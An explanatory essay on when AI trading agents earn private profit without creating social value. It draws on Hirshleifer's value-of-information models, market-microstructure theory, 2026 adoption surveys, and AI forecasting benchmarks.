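# When profit-seeking AI trading agents create private gains without social value

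## Trading profit, social value and AI trading agents

An AI trading agent is software that uses machine learning or a language model to choose and place trades in a financial market without a person approving each one. People and firms run such software for private gain, which is what a trader earns from trading, net of the trader's own costs. Social value is the sum of gains and losses to everyone affected, including resources used up. A trade can increase private gain while reducing social value, because much of what one trader earns is another trader's loss. Economists worked out when this happens long before language models existed. Their results depend on who knows what, who trades first and who pays, so they apply to software as well as to people.

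### How a trade makes money

When a buyer pays $100 for a share that soon sells for $103, the buyer gains $3 and the seller misses out on the same $3. The seller may still have had a good reason to sell. A retired teacher might need cash for a new roof, or a pension fund might move from shares into bonds as its members age. Economists call such sellers noise traders, a term for anyone who trades by mistake or for reasons unrelated to information about value. Many noise traders get what they wanted from the trade.

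The party on the other side of a trade is often a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day. It earns its money from the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which others can immediately buy and sell. Part of the spread pays for staff and computers. Another part covers adverse selection, the loss a trader expects because the people most eager to trade may know more.

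The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this in 1985. In a simple version, a share will turn out to be worth either $103 or $97, with equal odds, and one customer in ten already knows which. That customer always trades in the right direction, while the other nine buy or sell at random. An order to buy therefore raises the probability of the higher value from 50% to 55%, and the share's expected value from $100 to $100.30. The market maker has to charge that much to break even. By the same reasoning, it can pay a seller only $99.70, so the spread is 60 cents. It loses $2.70 a share to the informed customer and earns an average of 30 cents a share from each of the other nine, or $2.70 in total. If two customers in ten are informed, the spread doubles to $1.20.

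The market maker recovers its losses to informed traders by charging noise traders more, and some of them stop trading. Someone who would gain 20 cents a share from selling will not pay 30 cents a share to do it, so that 20-cent gain is lost. Informed trading can therefore damage liquidity, which is how easily people can trade an asset quickly without moving its price.

Yet a market without noise traders might not work at all. If everyone traded only on superior information, an offer to buy would be a reason not to sell. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) points out that the standard models need noise traders to keep the market from failing and to partly hide informed traders.

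In return, informed traders can offer price informativeness, which is how much an observer can learn from a market price about what an asset is worth. Galanis explains that when a trader sells because they think the price is too high, the others see the price fall, try to work out what the seller knew, and revise their own estimates. Prices often still miss some of what traders know. Galanis cites work by Page and Siemroth (2021) on 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. Galanis also cites Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), who studied prediction markets outside the laboratory, where people trade contracts on the outcomes of events. Informed traders were a small minority, and the markets that had them forecast better than those that did not.

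### Counting gains and losses

A better forecast is worth something to society if somebody uses it. Company managers, lenders and regulators all look at market prices, and a more accurate price may lead them to a better decision. Call the total gain from better decisions outside the market *D*. Call the gain from sharing risk and from trading when needed *R*; the teacher's roof belongs here, and so does a farmer's relief at fixing the price of wheat before the harvest. Finally, let *C* stand for the resources that all contenders use up in pursuit of trading profit, losers included: electricity, computers, the working hours of engineers. Then

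Social value = *D* + *R* − *C*

One trader's books look different. They contain that trader's own share of the benefit from risk-sharing and timely trading, *r*, and the trader's own costs, *c*. They also contain a transfer, *t*, which is money won from or lost to other traders:

Private gain = *t* + *r* − *c*

The private gains of everyone in the market add up to *R* − *C*, because the transfers between traders cancel out. The better decisions in *D* mostly benefit people who never placed a trade, so they add little to any trader's profit. A trader deciding whether to buy a faster computer or a better forecast therefore considers *t*, which is worth nothing to society, and has little reason to consider *D*.

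Suppose the owner of an AI trading agent spends $12,000 on a forecast. The agent buys 10,000 shares at $100, one minute before public news raises the price to $103. The owner gains $30,000 on the shares, or $18,000 after the cost of the forecast. The sellers are $30,000 worse off than if they had waited a minute. If no decision outside the market changes, society loses the $12,000 spent learning something that everyone was about to hear for free. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the general form of this result in 1971.

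Small changes to the story alter the total a good deal, while the owner's profit stays put.

| What happens | Agent's owner | Sellers | Others | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside decision changes | +$18,000 | −$30,000 | $0 | −$12,000 |
| A rival also spends $12,000 and arrives too late | +$18,000 | −$30,000 | −$12,000 | −$24,000 |
| The early price stops a project that would have wasted $50,000 | +$18,000 | −$30,000 | +$50,000 | +$38,000 |

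The last row needs a lead longer than a minute, since hardly any company changes its plans that fast. It also shows the reverse gap, with society gaining more than the owner. An owner who expected to win only $10,000 from other traders would never have paid for a forecast worth $50,000 to somebody else.

The $30,000 is a transfer whether or not the sellers would have sold during that minute anyway. If they would have, they lose nothing by dealing with the agent, and the loser is the buyer whom the agent displaced, who would otherwise have made the $3 a share. The $12,000 is a social cost only to the extent that it pays for real resources. If $5,000 of it is pure profit for the firm that sold the data, that $5,000 is also a transfer, and the social loss falls to $7,000.

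The sum also treats every dollar alike. Winning $30,000 from a rival hedge fund produces the same total as winning it from a few hundred pensioners, though many people would object only to the second. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that the definition of value should include who gains. It distinguishes creating value from capturing it and treats profit as a partial signal of social benefit. The argument concerns whole economies transformed by AI, and it provides no way to weigh a pensioner's dollar against a fund's. It still gives a reason for caution, because the sum can show that a trade wasted resources but can't establish that a transfer was harmless.

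### The kinds of agent in use

Computers have placed orders on exchanges for decades, but most of that software is not an AI trading agent in the sense used here. According to CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, agents change what portfolio managers decide. Instead of deciding on each trade, managers set the limits and thresholds within which the agent trades and specify when it must refer a matter to a person.

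Fast exchange algorithms are the oldest systems related to AI trading agents. They post, cancel and fill orders in fractions of a second, and they were common enough by 2011 for Hendershott and colleagues to measure their effect on liquidity. Many follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Those that use machine learning to choose their orders count as AI trading agents.

A reinforcement-learning trader begins with no strategy. It tries out orders, records what each one earned, and shifts towards the profitable ones. Economists have mostly studied these programs in artificial markets. Dou and colleagues (2025) simulated them as speculators, and Colliard and colleagues (2025) experimented with algorithms acting as market makers. These experiments can show how the programs behave, but not how many firms use them to trade real money.

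Blockchain bots trade on public ledgers such as Ethereum's, often against an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by formula. In a common design, the product of the two quantities must stay constant. A pool with 100 tokens and $10,000 starts at a price of $100 per token, and a buyer who takes out one token has to put in about $101. The formula doesn't take in outside information, so the pool's price becomes outdated whenever the token's price moves elsewhere, and bots compete to correct it. Anyone can run a bot without a broker's permission, which makes them hard to count. Like exchange algorithms, many of these bots follow fixed rules and don't learn.

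Language-model agents are the newest type of trading agent. The owner writes an instruction in ordinary English, and the model reads news or company accounts, looks up prices and sends orders through whatever software it can access. These agents are far slower than an exchange algorithm, but the general public can use them because they don't need a programmer.

### Who uses them in late 2026

The largest opening of AI agent trading to the public came on May 27, 2026, when the American retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its platform. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link language models to other software. Each agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. At launch, agents could trade only equities. The customer is notified of each trade and can disconnect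 the agent at any time, but the agent may place orders without the customer's input on each one. Robinhood states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit these agents, and that customers bear the risk.

Robinhood's announcement suggested uses that differ in social value. An agent that diversifies a long-term investor's portfolio because too much of it is in one industry reduces risk, which adds to *R*. An agent that buys "oversold" stocks and waits for them to rebound would profit mainly through a transfer. It might also create some social value by supplying liquidity to people in a hurry to sell, if it is right about which stocks are oversold. Early results on what such agents earn in practice are mixed at best.

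*Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* (Robinhood, 2026) reports that by September 29 customers had opened more than 150,000 of these accounts and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes the agents as "transacting" that often, which is almost certainly too strong. That is about 200 uses per account per day, and the tools include dozens of sources of market data, so a use can be just a price lookup.

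The same announcement introduced Robinhood Agents, which run in the company's app and require no technical skill. Roberts puts the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers, although Robinhood said the product was "coming soon" to eligible customers in the United States. By default, the customer must approve each trade, so the product is an adviser that fills in the order form. It becomes an AI trading agent if the customer switches approval off. Robinhood also offers data subscriptions for the agents, a household version of the $12,000 forecast. These include satellite images and a tracker of trading by members of Congress, and most cost $5 to $10 a month. Roberts adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

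Professional firms, by contrast, use a lot of AI but give it very little freedom to trade. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, surveyed the firms they oversee for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Jakubowski (2026) gives the headline result in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays further figures from a Financial Times story of November 13. Some 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents of some kind, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire and they reported on themselves. However, the gap between 80% and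 2% is too wide for these limitations to matter much.

The same story named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI decide on trades by itself. Citadel and Bridgewater are still expanding their use of AI across investment research and operations, as is Man Group, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. In the trade press, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) described a similar pattern more widely, reporting on November 27 that nearly half of the firms in another survey had generative AI in production.

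Traders at large institutions told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, published on November 20, that the risk of a rogue agent and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have a stake in that view, but other objections do not depend on anyone's job. Barnes (2026), in *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*, covered a discussion at a 2026 summit in Boston, where senior bond traders held that duties to clients must govern how far trading desks scale up AI and automation. A retail customer who lets an agent trade a few hundred dollars owes no such duty to anyone. Eden Simmer, who runs global equity trading at the asset manager Pimco, said in The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say* that when a large bout of volatility comes, the first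 step is to shut the machine off and go to the human. Pimco has traders who can take over, but most people with an agent in a brokerage app would have to step in themselves, and they may be asleep when it happens.

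## Profit from knowing a fact before others do

An AI trading agent that buys shares a minute before good news comes out profits from a head start. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer found that such a head start can be worth a great deal to the person who has it and nothing to society as a whole.

### Foreknowledge and discovery

Hirshleifer distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will learn in time anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. Discovery means finding a fact that would stay hidden unless somebody looked for it, such as the melting point of a new alloy or the millionth digit of pi.

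Much of the news that moves share prices is foreknowledge to a trader who gets it early, because it would have come out anyway. Companies publish their earnings on set dates, and statistical offices do the same with inflation figures. But a trader who finds out that a company's largest factory does not exist has made a discovery, at least if nobody else was going to check. The distinction is not always clear, because many frauds collapse by themselves after a few years, and in those cases the trader has only brought forward the date when the fraud comes to light.

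### One crop and two possible seasons

Hirshleifer's model has a single good, corn, and two dates. Everyone has 100 units of corn today. The future holds one of two states, which we can think of as a good season and a poor one. Everyone will get 200 units in the good season, which has a probability of 60%, or 80 units in the poor season, which has a probability of 40%. Everyone has the same tastes and beliefs, and no one can grow more corn or store it.

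They can, however, trade claims. A claim is a promise to deliver one unit of corn if a particular season arrives and nothing if the other does.

To compare outcomes, Hirshleifer needed a measure of how well off a person is, which economists call utility. He used the natural logarithm of the corn a person eats, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, and he gave the present and the future equal weight. Expected utility is then

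ln(corn now) + 0.6 × ln(corn in a good season) + 0.4 × ln(corn in a poor season)

With 100, 200 and 80 units, this comes to 4.6052 + 3.1790 + 1.7528 = 9.5370 for each person when nobody knows which season is coming.

Since everyone is identical, prices settle at the level where nobody wants to trade. A claim on the good season costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim on the poor season costs 0.5. Each price equals the probability of the season times the ratio of corn now to corn then (0.6 × 100/200 and 0.4 × 100/80). The poor season is less likely, but claims on it cost more because corn would be scarce then.

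Suppose one person learns for certain which season is coming and tells nobody. She is too small a trader to move prices. If the season will be good, her 80 units of poor-season corn will never exist, but only she knows that. She sells claims on them for 40 units of today's corn, which she spends on claims to 133.3 units of good-season corn. She will eat 333.3 units instead of 200. If the season will be poor, she sells claims on her 200 units of good-season corn for 60 units of today's corn, buys claims to 120 units of poor-season corn, and eats 200 units instead of 80. Her utility is 10.4143 if the season is good and 9.9035 if it is poor. With a 60% chance of a good season, her average utility is 10.2100.

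The rise from 9.5370 to 10.2100 is the same improvement she would get from having 40% more corn at both dates, whichever season came.

She can do better by speculating. So far she has traded only the future corn she knew to be worthless and kept her 100 units to eat today. Her total wealth is worth 200 units of today's corn: the 100 she has, 60 for the good-season corn and 40 for the poor-season corn. If she knows the season will be good, she can spend all 200 on good-season claims at 0.3 each and get 666.7 of them. Then she announces what she knows. Once everyone is certain of a good season, the price of a good-season claim rises to 1 × 100/200, or 0.5, and her claims are worth 333.3 units of today's corn. She keeps half of the claims to eat later and sells the rest for 166.7 units to eat now.

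If the season will be poor, she buys 400 claims at 0.5, and her announcement raises their price to 1.25, which brings her wealth to 500. She eats 250 units now and 200 later. Her expected utility across both cases is 10.8830, an improvement equivalent to 96% more corn at both dates. Her future meals are the same as they were without speculation, so all of the extra gain comes from corn that exists today and that someone else would have eaten.

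Finally, suppose an outsider tells everyone at the same time whether the season will be good or poor. If it will be good, they would all like to sell their poor-season claims, but nobody will buy. Prices adjust immediately, and everyone ends up with the corn they started with. Utility is 9.9035 if the news is good and 8.9873 if it is bad. The average is 9.5370, the same as with no information.

| Who knows the season in advance | Corn now | Corn later if good | Corn later if poor | Expected utility |
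|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.5370 |
| One person, who trades only future corn | 100 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who also speculates | 166.7 or 250 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.5370 |

The community should therefore pay nothing for the information, even though one member would pay a lot to be the only one who has it. Her gain is purely a transfer. In a good season, her additional 133.3 units come from neighbors who accepted claims that would have paid out only in a poor season. Any real resources she spent to learn which season was coming are a loss to society. Hirshleifer compared this to mining gold to have more money, since prices adjust and the larger stock is no more useful as money than the smaller one.

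A third way to profit is to sell the information itself. The possible gain is larger because it isn't limited by the seller's own wealth. But the seller has to prove that the information is real, since anyone can claim to know the future. An AI forecaster's long public record partly solves this problem, and start-ups now use such records to sell forecasts.

### When people can invest

It is easy to show that information is useless in a world where nobody produces anything, so Hirshleifer added a small investment. Each person may give up 1 unit of today's corn to produce 2½ units in either the good season or the poor season, but not both.

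Without information, everyone invests for the poor season. Corn for that season sells at 0.5, so 2.5 units are worth 1.25 units today, more than the 1 unit invested. The same amount of good-season corn is worth only 0.75. People end up with 99 units now, 200 in a good season and 82.5 in a poor one.

One person then learns privately that the season will be good. Society would be better off if she invested for the good season, since corn grown for the poor one will never appear. She invests for the poor season anyway, because she can sell that corn in advance at the old prices. Her 2½ units of worthless corn sell for 1.25 units of today's corn, which buys 4.2 units for the good season. Investing directly in the good season would give her only 2½. Her best plan leaves her with 337.5 units in the good season, compared with 335.8 if she had made the socially useful investment.

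If it is instead public knowledge that the season will be good, the price of good-season corn rises to 0.5 and poor-season corn becomes worthless. Everyone then invests for the good season and ends up with 202.5 units instead of 200. This gain to society comes from the change in how people invest.

The two incentives still differ by a ratio of 90 to 1. In Hirshleifer's example, private knowledge raises one person's expected utility by about 0.673, compared with about 0.007 for public knowledge. The exact ratio means little because it depends on his assumption that people can invest only 1 of their 100 units. If they could invest more, public knowledge would be worth more and the gap would narrow.

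Speculation can close part of the gap between private profit and social value. After placing her bet, the informed person wants the news to spread, which is useful in an economy with production. Even if she says nothing, her trades may shift prices and lead others to change their plans.

Hirshleifer reached a more cautious conclusion about discovery. An alloy that would make fusion power cheap, for example, would remain unknown if nobody searched for it, so the search can benefit society. But the finder can also profit from foreseeing which prices will change. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, spent years on mostly fruitless lawsuits against people who copied it. He could instead have speculated in cotton or in the land that grew it. Such profits have no fixed relation to how useful an invention is, so the reward for discovery may be too high or too low.

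*Hirshleifer on the Private and Social Value of Information*, a commentary on the economist's blog Uneasy Money, claims that the private incentive to make a discovery always exceeds the discovery's social value. Hirshleifer wrote only that it quite possibly may, and his model does not support "always". If an inventor has little money to bet and the market might move for many other reasons, the inventor could easily earn less than the invention is worth to society.

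### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that people can act on the news only by trading. Hirshleifer excluded even storage. If people could store corn, and everyone learned that the poor season was coming, each person would save 10 of today's 100 units and eat 90 at both dates. They would prefer that to eating 100 and then 80, so the information would have some social value.

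The production case depends on prices staying the same. The informed person invests in the wrong season because she can sell the useless corn at the old price. If her trades revealed what she knew, that price would fall and other people would start changing their investments. Finding out how far real prices adjust this way, and how much good that does, takes evidence that the corn model can't provide.

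The model assumes logarithmic utility and a certain forecast for convenience. Any similar utility function would give the same pattern, and a forecaster whose information only raised the probability of a good season from 60% to 80% would still profit at other people's expense, but by less.

The model's least realistic assumption seems to be that everyone is identical. The usual objection is that real people own different things and hold different beliefs. A baker benefits from low wheat prices and a wheat farmer from high ones, so news about the harvest surely matters to them in a way that it can't matter to identical corn owners.

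### News that arrives before the insurance

Early information can make both people in a potential trade worse off. Suppose there are two equally likely states. One person will have 100 units in the first state and nothing in the second, and the other will have the reverse. Each person's utility is the square root of what they consume.

If they make a deal before either knows the state, they can agree to split the 100 units equally whatever happens. Each is then sure of 50 units, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If someone announces the state before they can make the deal, the person who will have 100 units has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each therefore faces an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5.

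The announcement was free, true and available to both of them, but it lowered each one's expected utility by about 29%, to 5. A guaranteed 25 units would give the same utility, so each would give up as much as 25 of their 50 units to stop the announcement. Hirshleifer noted that a community of such people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading was over.

Economists now call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. It is separate from the waste in the corn model, where people spend resources on learning something useless. Here the information takes no resources to produce, and the harm is that people can no longer find anyone to take on a risk. In the social-value sum, *R* falls and *C* doesn't change.

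If the announcement comes after the two people have agreed to share, it does no harm, because each will get 50 units anyway, and it helps only if someone can use it to produce more. News that comes before people can insure adds a risk. This is the core of Hirshleifer's reply to the objection about different endowments, since the differences don't make foreknowledge valuable in itself in either case. The reply assumes that people can insure. Where they can't, early news doesn't deprive them of insurance, and a person who can save or move house in response may benefit from the warning.

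Differences in belief make the problem worse. A person who disagrees with the market thinks they have better information, and so does the person on the other side of the bet. Both expect to profit when the truth comes out, so both will pay to bring it out. Hirshleifer's example was a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who is sure of winning $90 in bets would not pay for the race alone, but several owners, each equally sure of their own horse, would share the cost, even though at least some of them must be wrong. Society would then spend $100 to learn something worth $5.

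The strongest challenge comes from newer models of whole markets. In *Welfare Analysis under Probabilistic Choices in a Rational Expectations Equilibrium Model*, He, Shi and Tolotti start from the usual result that informed trading makes people worse off. One reason is the Hirshleifer effect, in which informed trading brings the price closer to the asset's eventual value and so leaves less risk for people to share. Another is that investors earn a lower return for holding a less uncertain asset. In the standard model, traders keep buying information until its cost equals the advantage it gives them, so they make no net gain that could offset these losses.

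He and colleagues changed one assumption by having traders pay for a better chance of becoming informed, as when someone buys an analyst's report that may turn out to be useless. The first improvements in that chance cost less than later ones, so traders keep some of the benefit. Under certain conditions, this benefit outweighs the losses, and some informed trading is better than none.

The result shows that Hirshleifer's conclusion doesn't hold in every market. However, the simpler version of the model leaves out the welfare of the noise traders who supply part of the profit. When He and colleagues include people with risks to hedge, those with the largest risks do best when nobody is informed. The likely winners are speculators with little to hedge, who earn money by taking the other side of hedgers' trades.

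### How well AI forecasts in 2026

Hirshleifer's informed person knows the future for certain. No AI system does, but one can still profit from foreknowledge if it forecasts better than the people it trades with. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as good as the best human ones.

The clearest comparison comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap indistinguishable from chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

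Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Two months before the win, Metaculus forecasters had given it a 15% chance, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who comes first.

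ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows similar results. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains that a perfect forecaster would score 100 and someone who answered 50% to every question would score 50. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, typically score 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems score 68.8, both closer to the score for guessing than to a perfect score. Ordinary people score 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score a little over 61.

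The human scores on ForecastBench date from 2024, so people and machines have answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the adjustment for this grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and the large human lead it cited on Metaculus had almost disappeared by spring. But it also argues, importantly for trading, that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. Such a system could score well by repeating what traders already believe, and a forecast that matches the price earns nothing. Harford notes that AI systems forecast interest-rate decisions only as well as the market does.

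Some AI forecasters do beat the market price. The founder of a forecasting start-up told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Astral Codex Ten attributes such profits more to diligence than to better judgment, since an AI can look for mispriced contracts in hundreds of markets every week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this because the AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. The AI's winnings were a transfer from the traders on the other side of its bets.

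The contests measure foreknowledge almost by definition, because organizers can score a question only if its answer becomes public. In its spring contest, Metaculus scored bots on 297 questions about events that would resolve between January and May 2026. Everyone who cared about those events would have known the outcome by June. The scores are therefore good evidence that AI can obtain the kind of knowledge that Hirshleifer's informed person had, but little evidence about whether it can make discoveries.

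AI also makes foreknowledge cheap. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and drew on 212 sources. If only one trader buys such a forecast, they are in the second or third row of the corn table. If everybody buys it, prices move at once and all the traders are in the last row, each $8 poorer. But few of them will have the best forecasts. Wilson reports that in the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points a question and did far worse than the team of the ten best bots.

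### An earnings report and a crop failure

Two equally good forecasts can differ greatly in social value. Suppose an AI trading agent predicts on Monday afternoon that a retailer will announce unexpectedly high earnings on Tuesday morning. The retailer's managers already know the figure, and no one will open or close a shop overnight because of it, so the agent's profit from buying the shares early is a transfer from whoever sold them.

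Now suppose the agent forecasts a drought before farmers have sown their fields. A farm that plants maize will earn $30,000 in a normal year and $5,000 in a drought. Sorghum, which copes better with dry weather, will earn $22,000 either way and costs the same to grow. If the farmer thinks there is a 20% chance of drought, maize is the better choice, with expected earnings of $25,000. If the forecast raises that chance to 60%, the expected earnings from maize fall to $15,000. Switching to sorghum then increases expected earnings by $7,000 a farm, or $700,000 across a hundred farms.

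A forecast that raised the probability from 20% to 30% would not change which crop farmers plant, because maize remains the better choice until the probability reaches 32%. Traders could still profit from the forecast, since maize prices respond to any change in the probability.

The farmers' gain depends as much on when the forecast becomes public as on the odds of drought. An agent that buys maize futures, which are contracts to buy at a fixed price later, makes money whether the price rises before or after sowing. Once the agent has finished buying, its owner has good reason to publicize the forecast, as Hirshleifer's speculator did. The farmers gain their $700,000 only if this happens before sowing, but the owner may earn just as much if it happens a week too late. Early publication by a weather service would help the farmers without relying on any trader's timing, though it would come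 too late for anyone who had hoped to insure against the drought at the old premium.

A drought forecast is also unusually simple to use, because nothing a farmer does will change the weather. Many other decisions need a conditional forecast, which estimates what would happen if someone took a particular step. A city deciding whether to build a reservoir needs to know how much water it would have with and without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI, even though AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. A trader often needs only a traditional forecast, since betting on next month's rainfall requires only an estimate of how much rain will fall.

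## How prices guide real decisions, and what AI traders add to them

The best argument that trading profit reflects social value is that traders can't profit from information without buying or selling, and their orders move the price towards what they know. For example, a trader who forecasts a drought has no obligation to tell farmers, but the trader's purchases push up the price of maize futures. Anyone can look up that price and use it to make better decisions, which adds to *D* in the social-value sum.

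Most share trading takes place between investors, so the company receives no money from it. The company can still learn from its share price, as Galanis notes, citing a 2012 survey by the economists Bond, Edmans and Goldstein.

### From a share price to an investment

*Incentives for Information Production in Markets where Prices Affect Real Investment* (Dow, Goldstein and Guembel, 2007) models how this could work. A company can spend a fixed sum on a project that is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and its managers don't know which. Speculators can pay to find out, then trade the company's shares alongside noise traders. A market maker sees the total orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price at the company's expected value. The managers look at the market's response and decide whether to go ahead.

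Suppose the project costs $100 million and returns either $150 million or $70 million. The managers should go ahead if the probability of the good outcome is at least

(cost − low return) ÷ (high return − low return) = 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%

With no other information the probability is 50%, so they invest and expect to gain $10 million. If they knew the outcome in advance, they would invest only in the good case, and the expected gain would be $25 million.

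The price gets them part of the way. Say that the speculators' combined orders are as large as one standard deviation of the noise traders' orders, a measure of how much those orders typically fluctuate. The model then gives these results:

| What the managers have to go on | Good project goes ahead | Bad project goes ahead | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | $10 million |
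| The market's response | 90% | 23% | $19 million |
| Certain knowledge | 100% | 0% | $25 million |

The speculators have no connection to the company, but their research has added $9 million to its value, and they receive very little of that. If one standard deviation of noise trading is 1% of the company's shares, the speculators together make about $114,000 before research costs, all of it from the noise traders. If everyone traded twice as much, the speculators' profit would double, but the company would still gain $9 million, because the benefit to society depends on the size of the company's decision rather than on how much people trade.

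The model also applies to lenders. If the company has no cash, outside investors can watch the share price and provide the $100 million only when they expect to get their money back. As long as those investors compete with one another, the figures in the table stay the same.

### Why traders neglect new projects

This feedback also weakens the incentive to do the research. Suppose a speculator learns that the project will fail and sells the company's shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the managers see the price fall and cancel the project, it never loses money and the shares have no further to fall. The speculator earns nothing, even though her information was correct and helped the company.

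In the example, the chance that the company cancels the project makes a speculator's expected profit about 37% lower than on an identical project the company has already paid for. Dow and colleagues point out that information about a project already under way is what Hirshleifer calls foreknowledge, while information about one that may never start is what he calls discovery. Other things being equal, traders have more reason to look for foreknowledge, which can't change the company's decision. Other things may not be equal, though, because new projects are probably more uncertain and harder to research. Dow and colleagues leave the overall effect open.

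The problem is worse for projects that look unpromising at first. If the cost rises from $100 million to $115 million, the project loses $5 million on average, so a company with no further information will not invest. Its share price then doesn't depend on the project, and no speculator has a reason to be the only one studying it, even though it has a 50% chance of earning $35 million. If enough speculators studied it at once, good news could raise the share price and lead the company to invest, and the speculators could all profit. Dow and colleagues therefore find that two identical companies can attract very different amounts of research from speculators. They also expect research to decline in a recession, when fewer projects look promising, and investment to fall by more than the worse conditions alone would cause.

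A company can attract more research by committing to go ahead with projects slightly more often than the price justifies. When Hewlett-Packard agreed to take over Compaq, for example, the contract required either company to pay $675 million if it caused the deal to fail. In the model, a small commitment of this kind costs little because the extra projects nearly break even, while the extra research improves all the company's decisions.

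### What a manager can learn from a price

In the model, managers know nothing about their own project beyond the odds, which makes prices look more useful than they are. Suppose traders see from satellite photographs that a company's factory is idle, and sell the company's shares. The price is now a better forecast of the company's profits, and a lender might learn something from its fall, but the managers already knew the factory was idle.

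Now suppose the shares fall because hundreds of people who work for the company's customers expect to order less next year. No manager could interview them all, so the price combines information that the company would not otherwise have. A manager might reasonably postpone a new factory because of it. An economist who checked only how well the two prices forecast profits might find no difference between them.

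Prices can inform even experts. Dow and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Richard Roll that found the price of citrus futures improved on public weather forecasts, because traders had their own information about the weather. But a price doesn't include the reasons behind it. A farmer who sees maize futures rise can't be sure whether traders expect a drought, in which case the farmer should plant less maize, or a large export order, in which case the farmer should plant more.

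It is also hard to prove that managers learn from prices. Companies invest more when their share prices are high, but they would do so even if managers ignored the market, because a good opportunity raises both the share price and investment. A high price also makes it cheaper to raise money by selling new shares, whether or not the price is right. Dow and colleagues cite four studies from 2003 to 2006 as evidence that prices affect investment, along with a 2001 survey of managers by Graham and Harvey. They don't estimate the size of the effect, and they say most of their predictions still need testing.

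Some evidence supports the model's prediction that traders do more research on existing assets than on new projects. Hong, Lim and Stein found in 2000 that, among companies of similar size, more analysts followed those whose assets were large relative to their share price. But the number of analysts is only a rough guide to how much traders know.

The evidence on computerized trading is mixed. Galanis cites studies from 2011 and 2014 in which algorithmic and high-frequency trading improved liquidity and helped prices absorb information. But Galanis also cites Weller (2018), who showed that algorithmic trading can discourage people from acquiring information, so that prices contain less of it. These findings are compatible, because prices may absorb known facts faster even if fewer people look for new ones.

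### Why better analysis can weaken a price

Shimao (November 2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, found that this can happen even if investors keep looking for new information. The paper compares two investors. One visits a supplier and learns that orders are unexpectedly strong, which nobody has published. The other uses an AI model to find a pattern in public reports. Both can make money and both move the price, but only the first brings a new fact to the market.

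Most investors have some of each kind of information. The better their AI analyzes public records, the less a private clue changes their forecast, and so the less they trade on it. There is also an effect in the opposite direction. A better forecast makes an investment less risky, and investors who face less risk take larger positions. Shimao combines the two effects in one formula for how many more shares an investor wants when her clue improves by one unit:

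Response to the clue = weight on the clue ÷ (caution × remaining risk)

In a worked example, an upgrade to the investor's AI reduces her uncertainty about the business from 1 to 0.25, measured as a variance (the average squared error). Her clue is then less useful, so the weight she puts on it falls 60%, from 0.5 to 0.2. Her remaining risk falls only 20%, from 1.5 to 1.2, because part of it is luck that no analysis can remove. With her caution set at 1, her response falls from a third of a share to a sixth.

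If every investor makes the same upgrade, private clues have half as much influence on total demand, while noise trading stays the same. Shimao measures the effect by the precision of new information, which is how clearly an observer can distinguish private news in the price from noise trading. Precision depends on the square of investors' response to their private clues, so in this example it falls to a quarter of its previous level.

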